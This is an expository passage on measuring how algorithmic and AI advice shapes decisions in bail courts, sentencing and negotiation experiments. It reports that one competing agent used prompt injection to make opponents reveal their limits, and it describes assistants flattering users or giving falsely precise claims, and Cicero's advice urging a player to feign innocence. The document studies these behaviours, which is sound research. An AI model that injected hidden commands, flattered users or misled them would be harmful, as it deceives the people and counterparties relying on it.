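Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the judge made fewer mistakes. A mistake is either releasing someone on a signature bond who then misbehaves, or demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. The court never observes the second kind, because it doesn't learn how the person would have behaved without cash bail.

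Randomisation avoids this problem. Let q be the share of arrested people who would misbehave if released on a signature bond. Nobody knows q, but on average it is the same in both groups. Let B be the share who get cash bail, and F the share of all arrested people who get a signature bond and then misbehave. Cash bail was right for q − F of all arrested people, so it was unnecessary for B − (q − F). Adding the mistaken releases, F, gives an error rate of 2F + B − q. In a comparison of the two groups, q cancels out. For example, if the tool left B unchanged and reduced F from 18% to 16%, the error rate would fall by 4 points whatever q was.

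Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in error rates for any of the three kinds of misbehaviour. They also estimated that always following the tool would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions did. On this evidence, the judge had good reason to keep overriding it. The researchers present the results as an illustration of their method because the trial's data were incomplete.

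*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found the opposite in another set of bail decisions, where 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them overrode it no better than at random. Those judges clearly had effective authority in the cases where they overrode the algorithm, so a high override rate is evidence of human control but not of good judgement. Whether it should be called algorithm aversion depends on the court and the tool.

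### Recommendations that begin at a cutoff

Few governments will let researchers choose at random who gets advice, but many tools issue a recommendation only above or below a certain score. People just on either side of that cutoff are nearly alike, so a sudden jump in outcomes there suggests that the recommendation caused it. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines sentencing in Virginia, where courts adopted a risk score in the early 2000s for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, partly to divert low-risk offenders from jail and prison. Judges kept the final say. Offenders whose scores just qualified them for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet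 judges diverted fewer than half of all the people the tool recommended for diversion.

They also compared judges' actual decisions with a simulation in which judges always followed the tool. Young people have high risk scores because age predicts crime well, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Adopting the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with 15 points in the simulation. It lengthened their sentences by 12% relative to those of older defendants, compared with 53% in the simulation. By this measure, the tool's actual effect on young defendants was about a quarter of what full compliance would have produced.

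The simulation shows that judges departed from the tool in a consistent direction, in pursuit of an aim that its designers had not included. An overall override rate would have shown only that they departed from it often. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in the published version of the study, likewise conclude that the pattern of departures suggests judges had other objectives. They detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. In the 2019 version, they also reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

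Judges differ widely in how closely they follow the advice, and follow it inconsistently for different types of defendant, so a single figure for all judges leaves out much of the variation. Stevenson and Doleac identified a group of courts where the recommendation had the largest effect at the cutoff. Racial disparities increased in those courts after adoption, but they found no such increase statewide. In a summary of research on judges' resistance to these tools, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that researchers tend to assume without evidence that people rely on them uncritically.

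### Whether the advice informed or protected

A jump at a cutoff shows that the recommendation affected the decision, but not why. The judge may have learned something from it or felt safer following it. The ceasefire negotiator, for example, expected less blame for a failure if she followed the higher score. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, looked for such an effect among bail judges in Kentucky.

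Pretrial officers there telephoned a judge within a day of each arrest and described the case, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The officers could mention the defendant's risk level, which came from a checklist scored up to 24 points. Up to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. On 8 June 2011 a new law left the checklist unchanged but added a recommendation against requiring money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could still require it if they gave a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

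If a recommendation only conveys information about risk, this law should have changed nothing, because the risk level was already available. If it also reduces the blame judges face when a release goes wrong, they should have become more lenient in low- and moderate-risk cases. Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards the rate rose by about 15 percentage points, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

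Not all of this was due to the recommendation. The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright dealt with this in steps:

1. After the law, defendants with 13 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those with 14. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 points, because the label changed from moderate to high at that score and more of the high-risk defendants had earlier felony convictions. The recommendation seems to have added the difference, 6.2 points, to a base of 16%.
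2. At the boundary between low and moderate risk, the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 9.9 points after the law and 2.0 points smaller before it. She inferred that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases.
3. Part of the 6.2 points may therefore belong to the label. If the whole earlier gap of 6.5 points came from the label, its full effect would be 6.5 / 0.8 = 8.1 points, and the fifth of cases in which judges began to use it would account for 1.6. That leaves 4.6 points for the recommendation.

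Albright estimates that the recommendation increased lenient bail by 30–40% in cases near the cutoff, which is consistent with a rise of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points on a base of 16%. As a further check, she looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so judges learned nothing new from the label, but lenient bail still rose by about 15 points.

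This is good evidence that advice can influence decisions without informing anyone. The explanation based on blame is an inference, since Albright did not observe what judges feared. They may have treated the state legislature's recommendation almost as an instruction, or found it easier not to give a reason. On the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright describes the finding more broadly, as consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions".

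Two other studies make the blame explanation more plausible. Many Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. Virginia's separate risk score for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, yet sex offenders' sentences became shorter on average after it was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges politically. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of misconduct before trial hardly changed. The judges are unlikely to have trusted the algorithm more just before an election,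 so they probably followed it because a visible mistake would have hurt them more then.

In the ceasefire case, asking the negotiator whether she believed the score would therefore miss part of the system's influence. She could honestly say that she thought 74 was nonsense but followed it anyway.

#### Large effects with frequent overrides

Kentucky also shows how misleading an override rate can be. After the law, the tool recommended lenient bail for every low-risk and moderate-risk defendant, and judges granted it to roughly 46% of them. Although judges rejected the recommendation more than half the time, it had one of the clearest effects in this literature. By the formula above, the recommendation removed at most (0.46 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 22% of the potential disagreements, not far from the just under a fifth removed in Dane County. Two courts are too few to suggest a general rule.

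*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research on AI in judicial decisions and concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. This seems to describe accurately how far judges have surrendered control, but it may be a poor guide to negotiation advised by a language model. The tools in these studies are scores and checklists that predict one kind of event, and the judges had made thousands of similar decisions without them. The tools did not produce arguments or drafts, or select which facts the judge heard from other sources.

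### What conversation logs can show

Language models leave a different kind of evidence, a written record of the whole exchange. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines whether Anthropic's customers lose control of their own beliefs and actions, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with its assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four named researchers work at Anthropic.

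They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. In one of their examples, a woman wants to protect a forest she knows is important. She is short of time, so she asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it, and the draft fails to express her position. Her beliefs are accurate and her values are her own, but her action does not fit those values. The negotiator who changed two words in a ceasefire text could be in the same situation.

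One can seldom tell from a transcript what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for such distortions. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each of the three kinds of distortion. For actions, "moderate" means that the user regularly hands over significant isolated decisions, and "severe" means that she hands over many decisions across different areas of life. The researchers then looked for signs that a distortion had occurred, such as a user who sent a message written by the AI and came back to say "it wasn't me".

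Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer. Signs that beliefs had actually been distorted appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%, which would be about 720 and 270 conversations in a sample of this size. The researchers detected no actual distortion of value judgements. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development.

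Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for actual distortion as a lower bound, since someone who regrets following advice has no particular reason to return and tell the machine. But the figures could also be too high. The ratings come from a language model made by the company under study. Its ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. Most of the users were also not professionals with colleagues and superiors who would read the result.

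The findings about how distortion happens may be more relevant to negotiators than the rates. The most common mechanism was flattery, in which the assistant confirmed what the user already believed. The next was false precision, in which it gave specific answers about things nobody can know. The distortions were most often about what other people think or feel. An estimate that the movement will accept a withdrawal of exactly 22 kilometres is a precise claim about what other people think, and a negotiator would have trouble spotting it as an error.

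User ratings might not expose the problem. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. A ministry that asked its negotiators how satisfied they were with the system could therefore get good results even if the system had this potential for distortion.

Sharma and colleagues distinguish disempowerment from deference. People defer to doctors, often sensibly, and in this framework deference is harmful only if it leads to false beliefs or to judgements and actions that do not fit the person's values. Their study therefore does not measure how often people follow advice. The framework also leaves out the government a negotiator represents, so a text could match her own values and still conflict with her mandate.

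The logs also don't record what the negotiator does with a draft after the conversation ends. If she asks for a draft, says thank you and closes the window, the transcript is the same whether she rewrites it completely or hands it over unchanged. To find out which she did, someone would have to compare the system's draft with the text that reached the mediator.

### Tracing a decision back through the system

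Researchers often have no random assignment, convenient cutoff or access to logs. They can still reconstruct how people built the system, who set its categories and how its users work with it. To do this, they read regulations, manuals and technical documents, interview designers and users, and look for choices that later users could not easily undo.

In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) examined the algorithm used to profile unemployed people in Poland. They found that its data were unreliable and that its designers had misapplied a psychometric model. The designers had also fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than to the results of their analyses, so part of what looked like a measurement of each person was a decision the designers had already made. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner also challenged the system before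 the Constitutional Court. According to AlgorithmWatch, his office argued that an act of parliament should have specified which data the tool could use.

*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) combines several methods to study how the clerks at the other end of the process oversaw the algorithm, and groups the influences on them into policy, organisation, professional role and technology. In the ceasefire case, one would ask whether the ministry's rules allow a negotiator to depart from the score, whether her superior expects an answer by morning, whether diplomats regard checking transcripts as part of their job, and whether the screen shows the packages that the system rejected. These questions can be answered without a percentage, and the answers could explain a percentage that would otherwise be ambiguous.

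Where the software still exists, investigators can add a test by changing one setting and running it again. Suppose the system gives equal weight to the chance that the movement will accept a package and to how well the package fits the ministry's priorities. The scores then come about as follows:

| Package | Chance of acceptance | Fit with priorities | Score with equal weights | Score with 80% on acceptance |
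|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port | 70 | 46 | 58 | 65 |
| Withdrawal | 60 | 88 | 74 | 66 |
| Prisoner | 80 | 52 | 66 | 74 |

If acceptance counts for more than about 64% of the score, the prisoner package scores highest. If the negotiator always takes the highest-scoring option, whoever chose equal weights decided between a countrywide ceasefire and an exchange of prisoners. That may have been an official who accepted a default setting eight months earlier while thinking about something else. But the test shows only how the output would have changed. Investigators also need evidence about the negotiator to know how she would have responded.

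Investigators need to trace decision support in armed forces in the same way, usually with less access. Even if outsiders could find out how often officers reject recommendations, the figure would be as ambiguous as it was in the job centres. Interviews and training documents may show who defined the categories, how long a unit allows for a review, and whether an officer who disagrees has any other source of information. An investigator could then place each part of an officer's work on a range, from using the output as one source among several to only confirming it. The idea of distributed agency is most useful here, since the same officer may be at one end when gathering information and at the other when selecting an option. The method relies partly on people's accounts of their own work, which is a weakness because few professionals will tell an interviewer that they approve recommendations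 without reading them.

### What could be measured in a negotiation

Negotiators could use most of these measures if they kept the right records from the start. Very little of the information in them can be reconstructed afterwards, when everyone knows how the talks ended and people remember having had their own view all along.

| Measure | Records needed | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
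| Weight of advice | The negotiator's own estimate, written before any AI briefing, then the system's estimate and her final figure | The influence of the system on her thinking in earlier weeks |
| Agreement above the unaided rate | Choices by colleagues who saw the same material and options but no recommendation | Differences between her and her colleagues |
| Advice withheld at random | A list of the decisions for which the system showed no scores, chosen by lot | Small effects, if there are few decisions |
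| Comparison of texts | The system's draft, each edited version and the text handed over | Whether she left a clause alone because she agreed with it |
| Rerunning the system | The model version, settings, inputs and full list of packages, including those it did not show | How she would have responded to a different output |

Withholding advice at random gives the most convincing evidence in courts, but a single negotiation has too few decisions for this method. Suppose a team makes 60 recorded choices, and the system shows its scores for half of them. If around 70% of the choices agree with the system's advice, the standard error of the difference between the two halves is about 12 percentage points, compared with 2 in Dane County. The advice would have to shift agreement by about 23 points before the team could reasonably rule out chance. Choices within the same talks also depend on each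 other, which adds to the uncertainty. A foreign ministry would have a better chance of detecting an effect if it pooled many negotiations or ran the comparison in training exercises. Experiments with invented bargaining tasks avoid the problem by recruiting hundreds of people.

Writing down a first estimate takes much less effort. Before opening the system, the negotiator would spend a few minutes noting which package she favours, how far she thinks the movement would withdraw, and why. If she wrote "port package, 17 kilometres" one evening and submitted a withdrawal of 20 kilometres the next morning, the ministry would know she had changed her mind and could check whether the cause was the score, a remark in the transcripts or a telephone call from the capital. Recording her reasons for following the advice, as well as for departing from it, would help distinguish these causes.

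Such notes would also be dangerous to keep. If the movement obtained them along with her mandate, it would learn what the government expected it to accept and how much further the government was willing to go. A ministry might reasonably keep them only on paper in a sealed envelope, or not keep them at all. Negotiators who expect an inquiry to read their notes may also write first estimates that are easy to defend, which would be useless as a baseline.

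## What do experiments with AI advice in negotiation show?

Experiments with invented bargaining tasks let researchers observe more decisions than a single set of talks provides, and change one feature at a time, such as whether a system suggests offers or makes them itself. But the players are mostly strangers recruited online who stand to win a few dollars.

### One model in three roles

Zhu and colleagues recruited 324 people to play their chip-trading game in groups of three, and analysed the 81 groups (243 people) in which everyone finished. On each of a game's nine turns, one player proposes a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones. The other two privately accept or refuse, and if both accept, the program picks one at random to complete the trade. Every group played three games in random order, one with an adviser, one with a coach and one with a delegate. All three used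 the same language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players could ignore the AI on any turn, and nobody could see whether the others were using it.

In an earlier experiment with the same rules and pay, groups without AI scored 0.537 on average, where 1 is the largest possible total gain. The model scored 0.595 when it played all three seats in a simulation, so its advice was usually worth having, though the margin is modest. The table compares the earlier groups with groups that had access to each role, whether or not they used it, and shows which role people would choose if they played again.

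| Role | Change in group score | p-value | p-value after correction | Would choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.006 | 0.888 | 1.00 | 44% |
| Coach | +0.026 | 0.506 | 1.00 | 15% |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 0.033 | 0.10 | 19% |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI. People preferred the adviser, but only access to the delegate seems to have improved the groups' results.

The second half of that finding is weak. If access to the delegate made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this far from zero about 3% of the time. But Zhu and colleagues made three comparisons, and three independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have about a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of producing at least one false alarm. Their correction multiplies the smallest p-value by three, raising it from 0.033 to 0.10. They also report two other gains, which are the same result on different scales.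 The gain of 0.028 per player is 0.084 divided by three players. The gain of 0.043, which adjusts for players who never used the delegate to make an offer, is 0.028 divided by the 64.6% of players who did.

The estimate is also a little odd because it puts groups with a delegate at about 0.62, higher than the model scored on its own, even though players used the delegate for only about half of their offers. The difference is within the margin of error, but it suggests that the estimate may reflect something besides the model's skill.

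The timing also favoured the delegate. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the model took 10.55 seconds on average to respond. With the adviser or coach, players had to wait for the response, read it and decide in the time left, while the delegate made the offer for them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pushed people towards quick offers of their own. The comparison therefore concerns advice under severe time pressure, and a negotiator with twenty minutes to read three packages might do better with an adviser than these players did.

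### The human filter

Zhu and colleagues explain the delegate's apparent advantage by a "human filter". Players with an adviser or a coach changed or ignored the model's suggestions, so its best offers never reached the other players. Those who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, making it smaller in 49% of those cases and larger in 37%. The coach had even less influence. Only 30.5% of players revised their offer after its feedback, and players kept their original decision to accept or refuse a trade 96% of the time.

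For each accepted trade, the researchers added up what the two traders gained and noted whether the proposer had used AI.

| Role | Share of offers made with AI | Joint gain per trade, AI offers | Joint gain per trade, unaided offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 55% | 3.20 | 2.68 |
| Coach | 43% | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Delegate | 49% | 3.29 | 3.11 |

Offers made with AI produced larger gains in every role, although the difference was statistically reliable only with the adviser. These figures fit the idea of a filter less well than they first appear to. Offers that people made with the adviser, including those they edited, did almost as well as the delegate's own (3.20 against 3.29), and the number of such trades was nearly the same (158 and 160). Players bypassed the delegate slightly more often than the adviser, so bypassing cannot explain why the delegate's groups did better.

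Total gains from unaided offers differed much more. With the delegate available, 186 accepted trades began with an unaided offer and gained an average of 3.11, for a total of 578. With the adviser available, 157 such trades gained an average of 2.68, for a total of 420. This difference accounts for 158 of the 179 gap between delegate and adviser games, so most of the delegate's advantage in accepted trades came from offers the model had not made.

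### Players who went without help

According to Zhu and colleagues, the delegate's bold offers may have improved the market for everyone. In games with the delegate, players who made no offers with AI earned 21.6% more than players in the earlier experiment. They also earned slightly more than the delegate's users in the same games (average scores of 0.218 and 0.201). If the effect is real, the delegate's users did not gain at the expense of people who bargained for themselves.

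However, the 21.6% gain has a p-value of 0.054 before correction and 0.16 after it, and players chose whether to use the delegate. Skilled bargainers, who would have earned more anyway, may have been especially unwilling to hand over control. Zhu and colleagues note another reason to suspect this: the adviser's games contained about as many good AI offers, yet unassisted players in those games did slightly worse than the earlier players.

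Nobody in the game knew which offers came from a machine, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the gains might disappear if people knew. The movement's negotiators would probably want to know whether software had produced a proposal, and might be more suspicious of a generous one if it had.

### Error or preference?

There is a good case that players in the chip game made a mistake when they reduced an adviser's offer and earned less as a result. The researchers told players what each chip was worth and paid them according to their gains, and the players were anonymous and would not meet again. A small, even swap may build trust between neighbours or governments, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, but nine turns gave players little time to benefit from it.

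Players had no way of knowing how good the advice was, because the experimenters deliberately did not tell them in the instructions that the model outperformed people. Discounting advice of unknown quality is reasonable, and players did not discount it much. Their edits shrank offers by an average of 0.58 chips, while offers made with AI typically involved 12 or 13 chips.

They may also have been willing to accept lower earnings to keep control. One player who chose the adviser said she liked still having "full control", while another who preferred the delegate was happy for someone else to decide. The estimated gain of 0.028 from access to the delegate is about 16% of what a player in the earlier experiment earned, or perhaps 70 cents on the average bonus of $4.50. That is small enough that a player could knowingly give it up to make her own decisions in an hour-long game.

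One way to separate the two explanations is to tell people how much they lost by editing and let them play again. Mistaken edits should then become rarer, while edits that reflect a preference should persist. Zhu and colleagues did not run this test.

The ceasefire negotiator has further reasons to edit the system's proposal. Suppose it recommends a withdrawal of 20 kilometres and a large prisoner exchange, and she removes half of the prisoners from the list. She may have misjudged the movement, or she may know that her cabinet would reject the longer list because it includes a man convicted of killing a minister's brother. If nobody entered that fact into the system, it would score her edit as a loss. Her preference for control is less clearly legitimate than a chip player's, because her government would bear the consequences.

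A group's score also counts everyone's gains equally, whereas a negotiator works for one side. An offer that gives the movement five units more and the government one unit less would raise the total by four, but the government's negotiator would be right to filter it out unless she got something in return.

### Preparing to negotiate access to a refugee camp

The chip game has no documents to read, although an adviser can have the most influence during reading. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) studied reading before a negotiation in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*. Each of their 800 participants had 15 minutes to prepare to negotiate for an aid organisation that wanted to bring food into a refugee camp. A militia member controlled access to the camp and wanted his guards to run the distribution. The case consisted of 15 documents, some of them contradictory, totalling 6,977 words. One frontline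 negotiator helped to write the case, but the participants were ordinary people recruited online, and between 43% and 53% of each group had no negotiating experience.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four tools:

- **No AI:** the documents and a notepad.
- **Chatbot:** the same, with an assistant that had access to all the documents.
- **Completed analysis:** a chatbot and a finished analysis under headings that humanitarian negotiators use, such as each side's interests and the points on which they agree.
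- **Step-by-step analysis:** a chatbot and the same headings, initially empty, which the AI filled in as the conversation went on. Participants could apply or reject later changes.

The participants then answered written questions about the case. Two frontline negotiators had listed the points a thorough answer would contain, and a language model marked the answers against this list. The researchers had first checked the model's marking against the negotiators' own. Coverage is the average share of the listed points that a participant mentioned. Participants also rated their effort, their control over the process and how far the result felt like their own work.

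| | Any AI, compared with none | Either analysis, compared with chatbot alone | Step-by-step, compared with completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 3.65 points higher | 2.36 points higher | 3.19 points higher, but may be chance |
| Effort of preparing | No clear difference | No clear difference | Lower (6.17 against 6.55 out of 7) |
| Felt control | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
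| Felt ownership | Lower | Lower | No clear difference |

The improvements in coverage are real but small, and the test made them relatively easy. Participants answered the questions without the documents, but they could consult whatever they had kept from the preparation, which for those with AI included the chatbot's replies or the AI's analysis. Coverage therefore partly measures the quality of their reference material rather than their understanding of the case.

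Dropout is another reason for caution. Only 800 of the 1,712 people who started were included in the results. About 55% of those given the chatbot alone completed the study, compared with about 45% of those given either analysis. If the people who dropped out were mostly weaker participants, the analyses would look more helpful than they were.

The ratings of control are more informative about who decides. Average felt control was between 5.04 and 5.12 out of 7 in all four groups, so people who received a finished analysis felt about as much in charge as people who had only a notepad. In one sense they were right, since they could use or ignore anything they read. But they felt less ownership of the work, which fits the fact that the AI had written much of it. A ministry that asked its negotiators only whether they felt in control might therefore learn nothing about how much of their analysis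 came from software.

Participants rarely challenged the AI. Of the 2,992 messages they sent, 72 (2.4%) asked it to check, defend, correct or support a claim, and these came from 52 of the 481 people who used the chatbot. Others may have checked claims themselves, since they had the documents. But when participants later proposed a deal and listed its risks, the groups with AI identified no more of the risks than the group without it, although they covered more of the issues that a deal had to settle.

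The step-by-step version seems to have encouraged people to think more widely. With it, they were much more likely to ask what the militia member wanted, how the two sides' positions compared and what package might work. With the chatbot alone, they more often asked for help with reading. The completed analysis left many people with little to ask, as 37% of those who received it never used the chatbot.

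Negotiating experience was associated with better coverage among participants without AI, but not among those with it. Ma and colleagues present this as an exploratory finding. AI may have helped novices catch up, or experienced participants may have relied on its analysis and contributed less of their own. Probably both happened to some extent. The experienced participants were not career negotiators, whose preparation habits may be harder to displace. Field research with humanitarian negotiators provides better evidence about career negotiators.

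### Advice in the game of Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for territory. They talk privately, write their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time, so a player who promised an alliance may attack instead. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) found that Cicero, Meta's AI system, usually ended with more territory than humans who played the same power, though humans did about as well with powers that need careful coordination, such as Italy.

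In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues turned Cicero into an adviser. They ran 12 games with 41 human players, some of whom had never played before. On each turn, a program randomly gave each player suggested moves, suggested messages to other players, both or neither. Novices accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves and 6.3% of the suggested messages. Experienced players accepted 6.4% of the moves and 3.4% of the messages.

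These acceptance rates understate Cicero's influence on what people wrote. Cicero suggested the message "bounce in Galicia again?" to one player, who wrote "Do you want to bounce in Galicia again?" This counted as a rejection, although the meaning is the same. Gu and colleagues found many such near-copies.

Agreement rates can overstate the influence of advice. At the start of a turn, 80% of novices' planned moves matched the system's suggestions, and by the end agreement had fallen by 10%. But the system also adapted its suggestions to the moves and messages a player had already entered, so some of the agreement came from the system adjusting to the player, and the 80% figure cannot show who influenced whom.

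Players with both kinds of advice gained the most territory. Those with no advice did slightly worse than average, and those with only suggested messages also did worse. These differences are weak evidence at best because there were only a dozen games. Players may also have remembered advice from earlier turns, which would make it harder to compare turns with and without advice.

One rejected suggestion is an example of a good override. A player in charge of Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it again. When Russia asked about the attack, the system suggested pretending innocence. The player ignored this, asked Turkey to support the troops in Warsaw and kept the city. Gu and colleagues suspect that the advice sometimes served the aims Cicero would have had in the player's position rather than the player's own. For example, it might recommend attacking a power the player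 wanted as an ally. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, congruence was low because the system had learned to win games by itself.

People also learned to recognise Cicero when it played against them. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, even first-time opponents identified it with an average F-score of 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed detections and false alarms, and returning players did better. If a negotiator copies an adviser's wording, the other side might learn to recognise the adviser in the same way, which would make the secrecy of the chip game hard to maintain in long talks.

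### How much comes from the instructions and how much from the model?

A person who delegates a negotiation to an AI model influences it mainly through the instructions she writes. These take the place of a mandate, and the model has to interpret them whenever they don't cover a situation. Several experiments have had agents bargain with each other under such instructions.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI agents. The agents conducted about 120,000 negotiations over a lease, a job offer or the price of a chair. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Another model rated how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was. Agents with warm instructions reached agreement more often, but got worse terms when they did. In the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides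 could trade one issue against another, warm agents still earned more overall because more of their negotiations ended in a deal. When they reached a deal, agents with dominant instructions earned more for themselves.

The agent that obtained the best terms used prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a message so that the other side's model follows them. This made opposing agents reveal what they might be willing to offer. They rated negotiating with it so poorly that it ranked in the bottom 4% on that measure. The best agent overall prepared a detailed private strategy before each negotiation and had safeguards against revealing it. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations.

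In the ceasefire talks, an AI delegate that knows the government's limit of 25 kilometres could reveal it to an opponent who phrased a message the right way. An AI adviser that reads the movement's drafts might also encounter hidden commands, but it could only mislead the negotiator, as it would have no channel for revealing her limit to the movement.

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra tried to measure how much the instructions given to AI agents matter. Participants wrote instructions for both a buyer and a seller of a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide if they reached a deal. Every participant had the same goal and earned a bonus for achieving it. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in results, and a numerical encoding of their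 instructions explained about 63%. An encoding this detailed can also pick up chance patterns, so the 63% figure may be too high.

The results varied at least as much among agents as among people who bargained for themselves. Imas and colleagues attribute part of this to "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's goals. The gender and personality of the person instructing an agent helped predict how well it did, although the agents had no information about either. A government might therefore get a worse deal because its official is worse at writing instructions than the movement's, even if both use the same software.

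It would be wrong to conclude from the 63% that the model accounts for the remaining 37%. Some of the remainder is chance, since a language model can respond differently to the same text. More importantly, a share of variation cannot reveal an influence that is the same in every negotiation. Suppose the government delegates talks about withdrawal distance, and each combination of instructions and model leads to the following result:

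| | Vendor A's model | Vendor B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Firm instructions | 16 km | 19 km |
| Mild instructions | 20 km | 23 km |

The government does three kilometres worse every time with vendor B's model, but a researcher who used only that model would miss this. They would see distances of 19 and 23 kilometres and correctly attribute all of the variation to the instructions. Vaccaro and colleagues used one model throughout, so their competition could not reveal an effect like this. Imas and colleagues report that better models made little difference. But if both sides receive the better model, its advantages may cancel out, because the seller loses every dollar the buyer saves.

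*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) comes closer to showing what models add. It simulated consumer purchases in which a buyer agent with a budget bargained with a seller agent that knew the wholesale cost. Buyer agents sometimes exceeded their budget or paid more than the retail price, and seller agents sometimes sold at a loss. Some agents kept bargaining without reaching a deal. Buyer agents gave in more readily when they had a generous budget, even though they were told to get the lowest possible price. A delegate in the ceasefire talks might likewise offer to withdraw 24 kilometres because 25 was allowed.

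These failures were observed in 2025 models, and newer models may make them less often. The experiments so far provide fairly strong evidence that instructions matter, but much weaker evidence about how much the model contributes. Measuring the model's contribution would require giving several models the same instructions and testing them against a fixed set of opponents, so that improvement on one side doesn't hide improvement on the other.

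### What fixed payoffs leave out

In the chip game, a red chip is worth the same to a player on the ninth turn as on the first, so she has nothing to learn about her own preferences, only about the other players'. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, list several ways real diplomacy differs from such games. The possible moves are practically unlimited, and negotiators can agree to abolish the institutions that enforce the rules. Parties conceal and misrepresent what they want. They also pursue several aims at once, such as security and political survival at home, so deciding what counts as success is partly political.

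Even a realistic exercise can be hard to score. Ma and colleagues also asked participants which points they would need to clarify with the other side. The negotiators who designed the marking concluded that no fixed list of correct answers was possible, because the right questions depended on what each participant had proposed. The researchers left that item out of the analysis. On their main score, a proposal earns credit for covering an issue such as camp security, whatever arrangement it proposes.

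Suppose the system's draft is worth 80 points under the priorities the ministry sets on Monday. The negotiator edits it, and her version is worth 65. During the week, the mediator's questions lead the cabinet to realise that it cares less about artillery than about who collects customs revenue at the port. Under Friday's priorities, the system's draft is worth 60 points and hers 75. An experiment that fixed the payoffs on Monday would record her edit only as a loss of 15 points, even though by Friday it is a gain of 15.

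Researchers can still use games to answer questions that do not depend on the final value of a deal, such as whether a delegate exceeds a limit, reveals a secret or settles early. They can also count how often people edit a draft or question an analysis, though professionals may behave differently from online recruits. Pozniak and Sania recommend testing AI on bounded tasks of this kind and leaving people to combine the results.

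Advice that changes what a party wants is harder to test. If the system's summary had persuaded the cabinet that customs revenue mattered more than artillery, its next draft would score well under the new priorities, and anyone relying on that score would count the system's influence on the cabinet as good advice.

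## What happened when computers advised real negotiations?

Diplomats used computer models in treaty talks decades before language models existed. The evidence about the models' influence comes from dated proposals, treaty texts and the recollections of participants, many of whom had built the tools they describe. Assessing that influence therefore requires knowing who else could check the output and what else might explain the result.

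### Taxing mines on the seabed

The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea spent much of the 1970s negotiating rules for the oceans. Companies from industrialised countries hoped to mine nodules, lumps of metal-bearing rock on the deep seabed beyond any country's waters. One dispute was over how much a new international Seabed Authority should charge these companies. Developing countries wanted the Authority to collect as much as possible over a mine's lifetime. Industrialised countries wanted charges low enough, especially in the early years, for companies to risk the investment. The delegates had no source of detailed information about what mining would cost or earn.

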